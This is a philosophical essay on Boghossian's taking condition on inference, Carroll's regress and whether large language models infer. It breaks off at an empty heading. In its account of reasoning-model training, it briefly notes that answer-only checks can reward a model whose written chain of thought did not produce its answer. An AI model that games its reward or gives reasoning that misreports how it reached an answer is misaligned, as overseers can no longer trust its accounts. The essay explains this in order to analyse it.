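# The taking condition on inference and whether language models reason

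## What is an inference, and where in a language model could one occur?

An inference is a process in which a thinker forms or revises a belief on the basis of other beliefs. The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) gives an example in *What is inference?* A person recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so she concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian holds that a step of this kind is an inference only if the person takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Philosophers call this claim the taking condition and disagree about whether it is true.

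The disagreement now applies to computer programs as well as people. If a user types the two premises into a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the model will readily write that the streets are wet. Whether it has inferred anything depends on what an inference is and where in the model one looks for it.

### Inference, argument and consequence

An argument is a set of propositions, one of which is the conclusion. The rain argument has three: it rained last night; if it rained last night, the streets are wet; the streets are wet. An argument can exist without anyone thinking it, but an inference happens in a thinker. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes an inference as a movement of thought. In his version of the rain example, the person starts with the belief that it rained and ends with the new belief that the streets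 are wet. He leaves out the conditional premise, which fits how quickly people usually make such inferences.

Logical consequence, unlike inference, is a relation between propositions. A conclusion follows if it must be true whenever the premises are. The rain argument has the form modus ponens (from "p" and "if p then q" to "q"), which, as *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) notes, is valid whatever the premises are about. But an argument's validity does not settle what anyone should believe. If the person opens the curtains and finds the streets dry, the same valid argument gives her a reason to give up one of her premises, perhaps that it rained. Giving it up would also be an inference in Boghossian's sense, which he takes from Gilbert Harman's phrase "reasoned change in view". People also make invalid inferences and miss consequences of what they believe. Boghossian gives the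 example of Fermat's last theorem, which he says follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, though it would be bad reasoning to simply infer it from them.

In machine learning, "inference" means running a trained model on an input to produce an output. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, point out that this usage leaves open whether the process is an inference in the philosopher's sense. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, recommends that researchers say "inference" instead of "reasoning" when they write about language models, because to a statistician the word doesn't suggest a mind. Boghossian, however, uses the same word for something more demanding. Below, "inference" has the philosopher's meaning unless otherwise noted.

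### Basing, and who does the inferring

To explain what makes a succession of beliefs an inference, Boghossian starts from basing, the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Two neighbours may both believe that the streets are wet, one because she remembers the rain, the other because he is looking out of the window. Their beliefs have the same content but different bases. If she turns out to have dreamt the rain, only her belief loses its support. He may also believe that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, without having inferred that they are wet, because he bases that belief on what he sees. Boghossian calls basing the minimal core of inference. The philosopher Crispin Wright (2012) likewise describes the rain case as judging one proposition on the basis of accepting others, although he rejects the taking condition.

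One belief can cause another without the second being based on the first. For example, the belief that it rained might trigger, out of habit, the belief that the whole summer will be miserable, without the thinker treating the first as a reason for the second. Philosophers call this kind of transition an association.

It also matters who or what does the inferring. Philosophers distinguish what the thinker does (the personal level) from what some part of the thinker does (the sub-personal level). Vision is the standard example. The light that reaches the eye is compatible with many arrangements of objects, and the visual system has to settle on one before anyone sees a street with depth. In 1867 Hermann von Helmholtz described this work as unconscious inference, and psychologists still use the word "inference" for it. But the neighbour at the window just sees the street, without working out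 its depth from the light on his retina.

Boghossian therefore excludes the visual system's computations from his account. He places the rain case between what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 thinking, which is automatic and effortless, and System 2 thinking, which is deliberate and demands attention. Boghossian calls this middle kind "System 1.5". It is quick and fairly automatic, but it is also conscious and something the person does.

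Gottlieb and colleagues point out that seeing requires inference somewhere, but it does not follow that people infer when they see. Similarly, a language model might have an ability that requires inference somewhere in its machinery without the model itself inferring anything.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one, given the tokens so far:

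P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "It rained last night, so the streets are", a competent model will give "wet" a high probability and "aardvark" a tiny one.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a language model works in similar terms. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the token's list with information from the tokens before it, so that the numbers for "streets" can reflect the rain mentioned earlier in the sentence. A small network then refines the result. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's output. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations,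 which differ with every input. Training sets the weights, which are the strengths of the connections in the network, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

A forward pass yields only probabilities for the next token. To produce text, the software around the model picks one of the more probable tokens (called sampling), adds it to the input, and runs the model again. A 200-token paragraph takes 200 passes. Højer stresses that the same model operates at every step. The probabilities depend on the weights and the text so far, so the same text gets the same probabilities whether the model or a person wrote the last sentence.

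Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network text, often trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. Posttraining then adapts the network for conversation, using sample exchanges and human ratings. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from this that a model only ever predicts tokens and so cannot reason. The mistake is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

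A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) made the technique widely known. The user puts a few examples before the question, with every step written out, and the model continues in the same style. Sufficiently large models could then solve arithmetic and commonsense problems on which increasing model size alone had brought little improvement.

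Developers have since trained models to write such text without being shown examples. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, count OpenAI's o1 as the first of these reasoning models. Training often begins by having the model imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, a checking program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kind of text that earned a high score more probable. The check may cover the intermediate steps or only the final answer. If it covers only the answer, the model can be rewarded even when the written steps did not produce that answer.

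The resulting chains can be long, with trial answers and corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered that it was a sugar cube, and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra text helps because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. If the model writes down an intermediate result and receives it back as input, it can solve serial problems that, as Millière and Buckner note, no single pass could.

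Few people now dispute that language models solve hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems, and that leading models score over 80% on a test of graduate-level science questions. *Language and Thought* (2025) treats broad success as close to decisive, holding that the conclusion that models can perform inference "needs little argument" once it is clear that they do more than parrot their training data. But it uses "inference" to mean getting reasonably good answers across many subjects by something other than memory. Højer considers similar performances and finds only regularities that the model has absorbed from its data, with nothing in the design to enforce logic. The scores don't settle whether the process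 that produces the answers is inference, in which some beliefs serve as the basis for others.

### Three places to look

The obvious place to look for an inference is the text the model writes. A user gives a model the two premises about the rain and asks about the streets, and the model writes that it rained last night, that if it rained the streets are wet, and that the streets are therefore wet. These sentences form an argument, but a logic textbook can contain the same argument, and a textbook doesn't infer anything. The text would record an inference, or form part of one, only if the premises served as the model's reason for the conclusion. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reports what actually led the model to its answer, and only experiments can show how faithful a given chain is.

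Suppose the user asks for a one-word answer. If "wet" is a single token, one forward pass takes the model from the premises to its answer, and any inference has to occur in the activations. Perhaps activations in the earlier layers represent the rain, and later layers combine them with the conditional to represent wet streets. Or perhaps the weights just hold a strong link between "rain" and "wet", learned from many sentences in which the two words occur together. The output is the same either way, but changing the premises helps a little to distinguish the two. If the prompt states that when it rains the streets are "splonky" (a nonsense word from *Talking About Large Language Models*), no stored link between rain and splonkiness can produce the answer, though the model might still get there by copying the last adjective in the prompt. And even if the middle layers do combine the premises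 properly, this could be only a process in part of the model, as the computation of depth is a process in part of the man at the window.

One can also look at the whole process over time, including many passes, the text they have produced, and whatever the user adds. Suppose the model has written that the streets are wet, and the user then explains that the noise in the night was only a neighbour's sprinkler. The model withdraws its claim about the streets. This looks more like a reasoned change in view than anything in a single pass, because the model gave up the conclusion when it lost the reason for it. But it is also harder to identify the thing that changed its mind. The weights have not changed. The text has, and so have the activations computed from it, but a fresh conversation would normally begin without that text. Gottlieb and colleagues raise the related question of whether talk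 of what a model thinks concerns the underlying model or one of its many running instances, and they hope that the answer doesn't matter.

### The supposition about belief

Inference in the sense at issue starts from beliefs, and Millière and Buckner observe that if language models have none, the more demanding accounts of reasoning exclude them. Some evidence suggests that models have belief-like states. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello; researchers could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers altered such activations, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But tools trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. Friedman and Duede (2026), in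 *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think the usual methods of matching internal states to beliefs are too fragile for the purpose. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models have internal representations but leave open whether these are beliefs. We can ask about inference without settling this. If a language model has states enough like the belief that it rained and the belief that the streets are wet, does it get from the first to the second by inference?

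## What does the taking condition say, and what are the arguments for it?

The taking condition, in Boghossian's wording, is that a thinker who infers necessarily takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion "because of that fact". It goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who defined inferring as making a judgment "because we are cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it", so Valaris calls it "Frege's condition" in *What Reasoning Might Be*.

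Boghossian thinks Frege's definition of inference is roughly right but too demanding. A woman who only dreamt that it rained can still infer from the rain that the streets are wet, so the thinker must judge the premises to be true, but they need not be true. The word "cognisant" is also too strong, because one can be cognisant only of what is actually the case. On Frege's wording, nobody could infer a conclusion that the premises fail to justify. But people often do, as when a gambler sees a fair coin land heads five times in a row and infers that tails is now the better bet. Boghossian therefore replaces "cognisant" with "takes". On his definition, to infer q from p is to judge q because one takes the presumed truth of p to support q. Premises can support a conclusion either by guaranteeing it or by only making it more probable.

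How much the taking condition demands depends on what taking is. McHugh and Way (2016) reject the condition in *Against the Taking Condition*. They insist that it requires the thinker to represent the premises as supporting the conclusion, not just to treat them as if they did. For example, a baby sucking its thumb treats the thumb as if it gave milk, but presumably doesn't represent it as giving milk.

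The condition also has two parts, and a thinker can meet one without the other. Suppose a detective decides out of dislike that the butler is the murderer. The laboratory then finds the butler's fingerprints on the weapon, and the detective takes them to support his conclusion. But he had already reached that conclusion, and he would have kept it if the weapon had been clean. He has not inferred from the fingerprints that the butler did it, because his view of what they support played no part in his coming to believe it. McHugh and Way use the name "Consequence Condition" for the weaker claim that inferring always involves taking, whether or not the taking explains why the thinker draws the conclusion. Several of the arguments for the taking condition support at most this weaker claim.

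### Causes that are not reasons

Both sides agree that inference involves one belief causing another, and that causation alone isn't enough. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline, and his belief that he sees her makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, which leads him to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other.

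Boghossian thinks that one thought can cause another directly, without anything like the detour through the coffee, and the thinker may still infer nothing. In his example, whenever a habitually depressed man thinks "I am having so much fun", the thought causes him to think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". Boghossian (2016), in *Reasoning and Reflection*, considers why this isn't inference. The man's thoughts succeed one another because of what they are about, so he has the sensitivity to content that Hilary Kornblith regards as sufficient for reasoning. His fun is no evidence of anyone's suffering, but that doesn't explain why he infers nothing, because the gambler's five heads are no evidence for tails and the gambler is still reasoning, though badly. According to Boghossian, the remaining explanation is that the depressed man doesn't take his first thought to support his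 second.

We can test this by supposing that the man believes in a cosmic balance, in which someone else's pain offsets every pleasure, and that he thinks of the world's suffering for that reason. He now seems to be inferring, but the new story adds more than a taking. He also bases one belief on another, and perhaps follows a rule. McHugh and Way list these among several things that could separate inference from mere causation, along with rational dispositions and having an aim in reasoning. Any of them would rule out the original depressive's thought as an inference.

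They also argue, as Boghossian concedes in a footnote, that a taking could itself cause a belief through an accident such as spilt coffee, so the condition still needs the taking to cause the conclusion "in the right way". If philosophers can explain the right way for one belief to cause another in inference, that explanation may rule out the depressive's case as inference without the taking condition. His case shows that inference requires something besides causation, but that could be any of several things.

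The depressive would say "yet" rather than "so". A person who infers can always put "so" or "therefore" before the conclusion, even when the inference is quick and automatic. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, asks what these words could signify if not that she takes her premises to justify her conclusion, an observation he credits to Philip Pettit. The logician Dag Prawitz, quoted in *Fregean Inferences*, finds much the same thought in Frege, that besides asserting the premises and the conclusion, the thinker claims that the premises support the conclusion, and usually marks this claim with "hence" or "therefore". McHugh and Way reply that "so" may simply mark that the speaker is making an inference, just as "ouch" expresses pain without being a claim that the speaker is in pain. If "so" is like "ouch", it is good evidence that an inference has taken place but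 no evidence about what inferring consists of.

### Two kinds of inference, and one that nobody could make

Boghossian argues for the taking condition from the contrast between deductive and inductive inference. If a mathematician is told that her premises make her theorem very likely but don't guarantee it, she will rightly be upset, while a scientist who is told the same about his hypothesis can carry on. We can judge any inference by whether its premises guarantee the conclusion (the deductive standard) or only by whether they make it more probable (the inductive standard). Since both standards apply to any inference, they don't sort inferences into two kinds, yet intuitively there are two kinds. Boghossian suggests that the difference lies in how the thinkers take their premises to bear on their conclusions.

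McHugh and Way accept this account of the mathematician and the scientist but deny that it extends to everyone who infers. Someone who hears rain in the night and concludes that the streets are wet may have no view about whether the rain guarantees wet streets or only makes them likely. If she is reasoning neither deductively nor inductively, we don't need to posit a taking to explain which of the two she is doing. Boghossian could answer that she takes the rain to support her conclusion in some unspecific way. She may, but the contrast between the mathematician and the scientist gives no reason to think so.

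In his other argument of this sort, Boghossian returns to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose someone who knows nothing of Andrew Wiles's proof claims to have inferred the theorem in one step from the Peano axioms, the basic axioms of arithmetic. Boghossian thinks we would doubt that she had made the inference at all, not just that it was justified. The taking condition can explain this doubt, because to infer the theorem directly she would have to take the axioms to support it directly, and no ordinary person can. He makes an exception for people like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, to whom many more facts about numbers were obvious. He also compares inference with wiring, since we can imagine a creature built so that accepting the axioms makes it accept the theorem. He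 argues that any transition could be wired in, because the creature does not have to approve of the step.

McHugh and Way object that this explains one impossibility by another. Whatever explains why nobody can take the axioms to support the theorem directly will probably also explain, without mentioning taking, why nobody can infer it directly. They suggest instead that there are limits to how irrational people can be. Boghossian does say, in a footnote to the 2019 paper, why the taking is impossible. An ordinary person can't simply "see" that the theorem follows, and Boghossian suspects that every taking must rest on such an insight or intuition. But people can have false intuitions. Someone might feel certain that the theorem obviously follows from the axioms, take them to support it on that basis, and draw the conclusion. It is hard to see why this would not be an inference, though a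 very bad one. So the impossibility may be less strict than the argument requires.

### From a child's inference to a fully explicit one

In 2018 Boghossian approached the condition differently. He asked what epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, needs a notion of inference for, and answered with three features:

- Basing: the thinker makes the premises her reason for believing the conclusion.
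- Quality: because she has that reason, we can assess her belief as resting on a good or a bad one.
- Responsibility: we can hold her responsible for having reasoned well or badly, and count it for or against her rationality.

We can judge how well someone does something without holding him responsible for it. A doctor may find that a patient digests badly, but nobody blames the patient for it (except indirectly, if he eats the wrong things), because he doesn't control his digestion. Boghossian argues that if we are right to hold people responsible for their inferences, inferring must be a mental action, something they do and could have done otherwise. Someone who acts has an aim and a view about how to achieve it. The thinker's aim is to figure out what she has reason to believe, and her view is that these premises support this conclusion. This view is the taking, and since she acts on it,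 she draws her conclusion because of it. Valaris makes a similar appeal to criticism. Others can call you hasty or biased if you make a bad inference, whereas misreading the emotion on someone's face is closer to a perceptual illusion.

Taking may also affect how good an inference is. In an example from Valaris, Tom believes that a demon puts spots on people's faces and that those it marks soon die. Tom sees such spots on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a sign of advanced disease, so they are good evidence that Bob will soon die. Tom's belief is still unjustified, and Valaris blames Tom's taking the spots to be evidence, which he does only because of his irrational theory. A critic could reply that the demon theory is one of Tom's premises, and that the inference is bad because that premise is bad.

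Boghossian wants an account that covers every inference for which we hold a person responsible, from a child's to a mathematician's, and he places them on a scale. At the top is inference 2.0, which is fully explicit. People do it when they construct a proof, but also in ordinary life. He mentions those who asked themselves before the American election of 2016 whether there was really evidence for the conventional wisdom that Donald Trump would lose. His model of this kind of inference has six elements. The lower levels seem to lack some of them:

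| Element | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The thinker explicitly judges the premises | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) She explicitly wonders what else they support | yes | yes | seems absent | seems absent |
| (c) She explicitly takes them to support the conclusion | yes | yes | seems absent | seems absent |
| (d) She knows the principle that makes the step a good one | yes | no | seems absent | seems absent |
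| (e) She believes the conclusion because she believes the premises | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (f) She believes the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it | yes | yes | seems absent | seems absent |

At level 1.75, the thinker sees that the conclusion follows but can't name the principle involved. The rain inference belongs at level 1.5, because the adult who makes it doesn't ask herself anything while making it. Level 1.25 is for children's inferences. Jack, playing hide-and-seek, sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another. His inference is like the adult's about the rain, except that he may not be capable of asking what follows from what, or of thinking that one thing supports another.

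Elements (c) and (f) are the two halves of the taking condition. Most everyday inferences are at about level 1.5 and seem to have neither. Boghossian uses these apparent counterexamples to argue for the condition, by comparing the woman who remembers the rain with the depressive. Both explicitly judge one thing and then another, and in both the first judgment causes the second. If nothing more were going on in her than in him, she would only be associating, and we could not credit her with a reason, good or bad, or hold her responsible for the step. Since we can, something more must be going on, and Boghossian thinks that an aim and a taking guide her tacitly, without appearing in her consciousness. In his 2016 paper he describes fully explicit reasoning as the ideal that ordinary reasoning approximates, much as ordinary circles approximate a perfect one.

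The argument depends on the claim that only an aim and a taking could make the difference, and Boghossian is more careful about this in 2019 than in 2018. In 2019 he writes that taking is "one clear way" of making reasoning something the thinker does, and that no other way is obviously available. McHugh and Way agree that inferring is an action with an aim. They think the aim is to find out what is true (whether the streets are wet, say), and that a thinker can pursue it without a belief about how the inference will serve it. If she needed such a belief, she would first have to reason from it and her aim to the decision to infer. That reasoning would also have an aim, so it would require earlier reasoning, and so on without end. If they are right, responsibility requires that the woman be doing something when she infers, but she can do it without a thought about what the rain supports.

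### The Moorean phenomenon and Hlobil's objection

Suppose someone says, "My horoscope promised me great things this week, so I will pass the test. But my horoscope doesn't support the conclusion that I will pass." The speech undermines itself in roughly the same way as G. E. Moore's example, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* (2014), Ulf Hlobil uses the term "inferential Moorean phenomenon" for the fact that it is impossible, or at least seriously irrational, to infer a conclusion while judging that the inference is not a good one. By a good inference he means one that is permissible by the standard that applies to it, so a scientist can draw an inference while admitting that it isn't deductively valid. He is concerned with single, fairly simple steps, since a mathematician at the end of a long proof may sensibly suspect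 that it contains a mistake.

Hlobil finds the phenomenon puzzling. Two judgments can contradict each other because each has a content, something that it represents as being so. Inferring is an act and seems to have no content, so it is unclear how it could conflict with a judgment. Boghossian (2019) answers that the person who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion, and this taking is contradicted by their judgment that the premises do not support it.

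But Hlobil had already argued that an account of inference should explain why what the horoscope reader says is absurd, instead of starting from the taking condition as Boghossian does. Hlobil thinks this absurdity is what makes the condition attractive. To find a counterexample, we try to imagine someone who draws a conclusion without taking the premises to support it. If she doesn't take them to support it, then in some circumstances she should be able to judge, rationally, that they don't. We end up imagining someone who could say what the horoscope reader says, which is absurd. Accommodating the condition is too easy, since every theorist can supply their own notion of taking. In 2012, Boghossian held that taking consists in following a rule of inference, and that rule-following has no further analysis. Hlobil replies that following a rule while judging it to be incorrect is just as absurd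 as what the horoscope reader says, and that Boghossian has not explained this absurdity.

McHugh and Way go further and doubt that we need taking to explain the phenomenon at all. Someone who infers a conclusion that she judges her premises not to support is making a mistake by her own standards, and that is irrational whether or not she also holds two contradictory beliefs. They compare her to a person who says "The streets are wet, but I have no reason to believe it", which is just as odd. We cannot explain that oddness by supposing that whoever believes something also believes that she has a reason to, because the second belief would require a further belief about reasons, and so on without end. If the oddness has another explanation here, the horoscope case may have the same one. McHugh and Way allow that inferring commits a thinker to the claim that her premises support her conclusion.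 But people can be committed to claims they have never thought about, such as unconsidered consequences of their beliefs.

Hlobil's objection weakens some of the arguments more than others. The argument from "so" and "therefore" has little force left, because the oddness of saying "so" and then denying the support is what Hlobil wants explained. The argument from the depressive is weakened in a similar way. The depressive can add, without absurdity, that his having fun is no evidence for the suffering in the world. We can therefore distinguish his association from an inference by this lack of absurdity, without mentioning taking.

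The mathematician and the scientist are harder for Hlobil to explain. "Therefore the theorem holds, though my premises only make it probable" sounds absurd in a proof, but the scientist can say the same of his hypothesis. Hlobil's definition relies on there being a standard that applies to each inference, and that standard may depend on how the thinkers take their premises or on the conventions of mathematics and science. Hlobil also doesn't answer the argument from Fermat's Last Theorem, because the woman who claims to leap to the theorem does not judge that her leap is a bad one. That argument still has the weaknesses that McHugh and Way found in it.

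The arguments so far concern whether a thinker who infers takes her premises to support her conclusion. Hlobil sets aside the other half of the condition, that she draws the conclusion because of the taking, and the Moorean phenomenon could not establish it. The detective thinks that the fingerprints support the butler's guilt, and they do, so he never says anything absurd. Boghossian has to rely mainly on responsibility to argue that the taking must produce the conclusion. We do blame the detective for how he came to his belief, although his evidence is good. But perhaps we blame him only for not basing the belief on the fingerprints. Boghossian still has to show that the detective could not have based it on them without being moved by a thought about what fingerprints support.

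## Does the taking condition lead to an infinite regress?

If a thinker can't infer without taking her premises to support her conclusion, she must somehow form that taking and then move from it to the conclusion. If either step requires a further inference, that inference will need its own taking, which will need another inference, and so on without end. Philosophers trace this worry to a three-page dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the logician and author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

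### Carroll's dialogue

In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, who asks him to consider a short argument from Euclid:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then describes two readers who don't yet have to. One grants that Z follows from A and B but doesn't believe A and B. The other believes A and B but doesn't accept a further statement:

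(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second reader and to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept C. The Tortoise agrees, as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles now expects him to accept Z, since it follows from A, B and C. But that, the Tortoise points out, is another conditional statement, and he might fail to see that it is true:

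(D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise willingly accepts D as well, and Achilles says that Logic will now force him to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that whatever Logic tells him is worth writing down, and has Achilles enter E, which states that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes the spot some months later, the Tortoise thinks they have written down a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

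Carroll's dialogue is now a classic of the philosophy of logic. But nobody published a reply to it in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a paradox he published the year before (Abeles and Moktefi 2017, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*).

The Tortoise accepts A, B and every conditional in the notebook, but he still has not inferred Z. More premises can't help him, because A and B already entail Z without C. Achilles's mistake is to turn a rule, which permits a thinker to infer Z from A and B, into a statement for the thinker to believe. If the Tortoise believes it, he has one more premise but still has to move from the premises to the conclusion. A rule of inference therefore can't function as one more premise, which is why logic textbooks list rules of inference separately from axioms. The dialogue gives no reason to doubt that Z follows. It also doesn't show that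 critics of the taking condition are right to believe that people infer without any view about what follows from what.

Gilbert Ryle made a similar argument about intelligent action in general in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the idea that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers a rule or principle for what she is about to do. People can also consider principles well or badly. A chess player, for example, may think of a sound maxim that doesn't apply to her position. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of intelligent thinking, that thinking would need an earlier one too, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that people do some things intelligently without first thinking about how to do them.

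### Two regresses in the rain example

Following Carroll, Boghossian accepts that the taking can't be one of the premises from which the woman infers that the streets are wet. But Marcus argues in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity* that a regress threatens as soon as the thinker has to appreciate the connection between premises and conclusion, even if her appreciation doesn't count as a premise. In 2018 Boghossian distinguished two forms of the regress. The ingress regress concerns how she arrives at the taking, and the egress regress concerns how she gets from the taking to the conclusion.

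Besides her two premises about the rain, the taking condition requires the woman to have this:

- First taking: the two premises support the conclusion that the streets are wet.

Suppose that she can reach the first taking only by inference, perhaps from the general principle that modus ponens is valid and the observation that her premises have the right form for it. That inference needs a taking too:

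- Second taking: the general principle and the observation support the first taking.

If she can reach the second taking only by inference, she needs another:

- Third taking: her grounds for the second taking support it.

This is the ingress regress. She needs the third taking before she can have the second, and the second before she can have the first. Each taking requires another before it, without end, so she can never have the first.

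For the egress regress, suppose that she simply has the first taking, however she came by it. She still hasn't concluded that the streets are wet. If the taking leads her to the conclusion by way of an inference, that inference has three starting points, the two premises and the first taking, and it requires a new taking:

- Second taking: the two premises and the first taking together support the conclusion that the streets are wet.

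If this leads to the conclusion only by inference, she needs yet another:

- Third taking: the two premises and the first two takings together support the conclusion that the streets are wet.

These three takings correspond to C, D and E in Achilles's notebook. Marcus explains why a defender of the taking condition can't easily let the person inferring stop at the first taking and just be moved by it. The condition is attractive because a person who infers doesn't seem to be moved blindly by her premises. If she may be moved blindly by her taking, it is unclear why she may not be moved blindly by the premises themselves.

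An endless series can be harmless. Marcus gives the example of someone who believes that 5 is greater than 1. She also believes that 6 is greater than 1, that 7 is, and so on, but these beliefs don't have to pass through her mind one by one. The ingress regress is vicious because she can have each taking only after she has the next one, so if it is real she can't start an inference. In the egress regress, she can have as many takings as she likes, but each was supposed to bring her to the conclusion and does so only with the help of another. If that regress is real, she can't finish the inference.

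Since people do make inferences, at least one of the assumptions that generate the regress must be false. The false one may be the taking condition itself, or the assumption that a thinker can reach a taking, or act on one, only by inference. Marcus's own solution is that understanding the premises already includes appreciating what they support, so no separate steps are needed.

### Inference as following a rule

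One natural response to Carroll is to treat the taking as following a rule, since a rule is not a premise. Boghossian tried this in *What is inference?* His example is a rule to answer any email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. Someone who follows this rule treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, so following a rule seems to include a taking. Rules would also explain why our ability to infer is so general. Someone who knows almost nothing about Malament-Hogarth space-times (studied in relativity theory) can still confidently infer that a particular space-time has no Cauchy surface, if she accepts that it is a Malament-Hogarth space-time and that such space-times have no Cauchy surface. She didn't learn this inference and the rain inference separately. She seems to have accepted one rule, modus ponens, that covers both.

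The difficulty is explaining how a rule guides anyone. A person who answers an email at once because she is bored conforms to the email rule without following it. To follow it, she has to answer because of the rule. But a rule is an abstract object, so it can affect what she does only if she is in some state that represents it. Boghossian describes how that state would guide her: she knows that the rule requires an immediate answer, notices that an email has arrived, and infers that she must answer it now. If every inference is a case of following a rule, and following a rule always involves an inference, nobody can do either.

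Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, sets out this regress. Someone following the email rule has to infer what it requires of her now. To make that inference, she has to follow a rule of inference such as modus ponens. To follow that rule, she has to infer what it requires, and so on. Each inference has a different conclusion, so she can't use one in place of the others. This is the egress regress again. The rule has replaced the taking, but it is still unclear how a general state leads to a particular step.

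Assigning the work to a sub-personal mechanism doesn't stop the regress if the mechanism has to work in the same way. As Wright remarks, sub-personal systems are no better than people at completing infinitely many tasks. Another option is to reduce rule-following to a disposition, so that a person follows modus ponens if she tends to believe q whenever she believes p and "if p then q". Having this tendency doesn't require her to infer anything. But Boghossian objects that following modus ponens is supposed to explain why she has the tendency, and the tendency can't explain itself. The reduction also leaves out the taking, since it requires only that one thought cause another.

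Boghossian therefore concluded that rule-following can't be analysed further. He seemed uncomfortable with the rule-following account, and Broome (2012), commenting on the paper, detects "some anxiety" about it. If rule-following can't be analysed, the argument that it always requires an inference no longer applies. But the account then can't explain how a rule guides a thinker, which was the original question.

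Wright shows that the problem arises for any state that represents a step as good, whether or not the state involves a rule, because what it represents must be either general or specific. If it is general, the woman takes all steps of a certain kind to be good. She then has to infer that the step from the rain to the wet streets is of that kind, and therefore good, which leads to the egress regress. If it is specific, it concerns only these premises and this conclusion, so she has nothing to work out. But she can reason by modus ponens about any number of subjects she has never considered, and she would need a new specific taking for each. It is hard to see where all of these would come from unless she infers them from some general grasp of modus ponens, so a specific taking leads to the ingress regress.

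### Intuition

Boghossian once thought that these regresses could not be answered, but by 2018 he thought that both could be, though he only sketched his answers. He answers the ingress regress by holding that basic takings, which a thinker doesn't derive from other takings, come from intuition. An intuition in this sense is a way things seem to a person when she thinks about them, much as a stick in water looks bent when she looks at it. On this view, the woman takes her premises to support her conclusion because she has a vivid impression that whenever the premises of a modus ponens argument are true, the conclusion must be true. She doesn't reach that impression by inference, so the regress stops.

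Boghossian's 2019 discussion of perception suggests a reply to the suspicion that getting from the impression to the taking still requires an inference. If a man sees a face that looks to be Paul's, he can just believe that it is Paul. He doesn't have to take the way the face looks as support for this belief, because his experience already presents the person as Paul. Boghossian thinks one could say something similar about intuition.

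This works only if the thinker's intuition and her taking have the same content. Boghossian describes a general intuition about all arguments of the same form, but the taking she needs is about rain and streets. If she has to apply the general intuition to the rain, she may again need another inference. Boghossian would do better to give her a specific intuition that these premises support this conclusion. She can have any number of specific intuitions without inferring them, just as she can see the depth of any number of new streets without inferring it. Some mechanism in her has to produce the intuitions, and Wright may be correct that it would have to draw on general information. But its steps would be sub-personal, and Boghossian applies the taking condition only to what the person does.

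Boghossian adds that nobody can enter a basic taking through testimony. This restriction, which may look arbitrary, helps him with a kind of case that Wright mentions in a footnote. Suppose a mathematician tells a student that the axioms of arithmetic support Fermat's Last Theorem. The student accepts the axioms and, because of what she has been told, the theorem too. She seems to judge the theorem true because she takes the axioms to support it, which is how Boghossian defines inferring. But Wright observes that the thinker in such a case hasn't carried out the inference herself. Boghossian can reply that the student has only a belief about support, which isn't the kind of taking that inference requires. The intuition reply to the ingress regress therefore looks sound, provided that such intuitions exist and can be specific.

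### The tennis player

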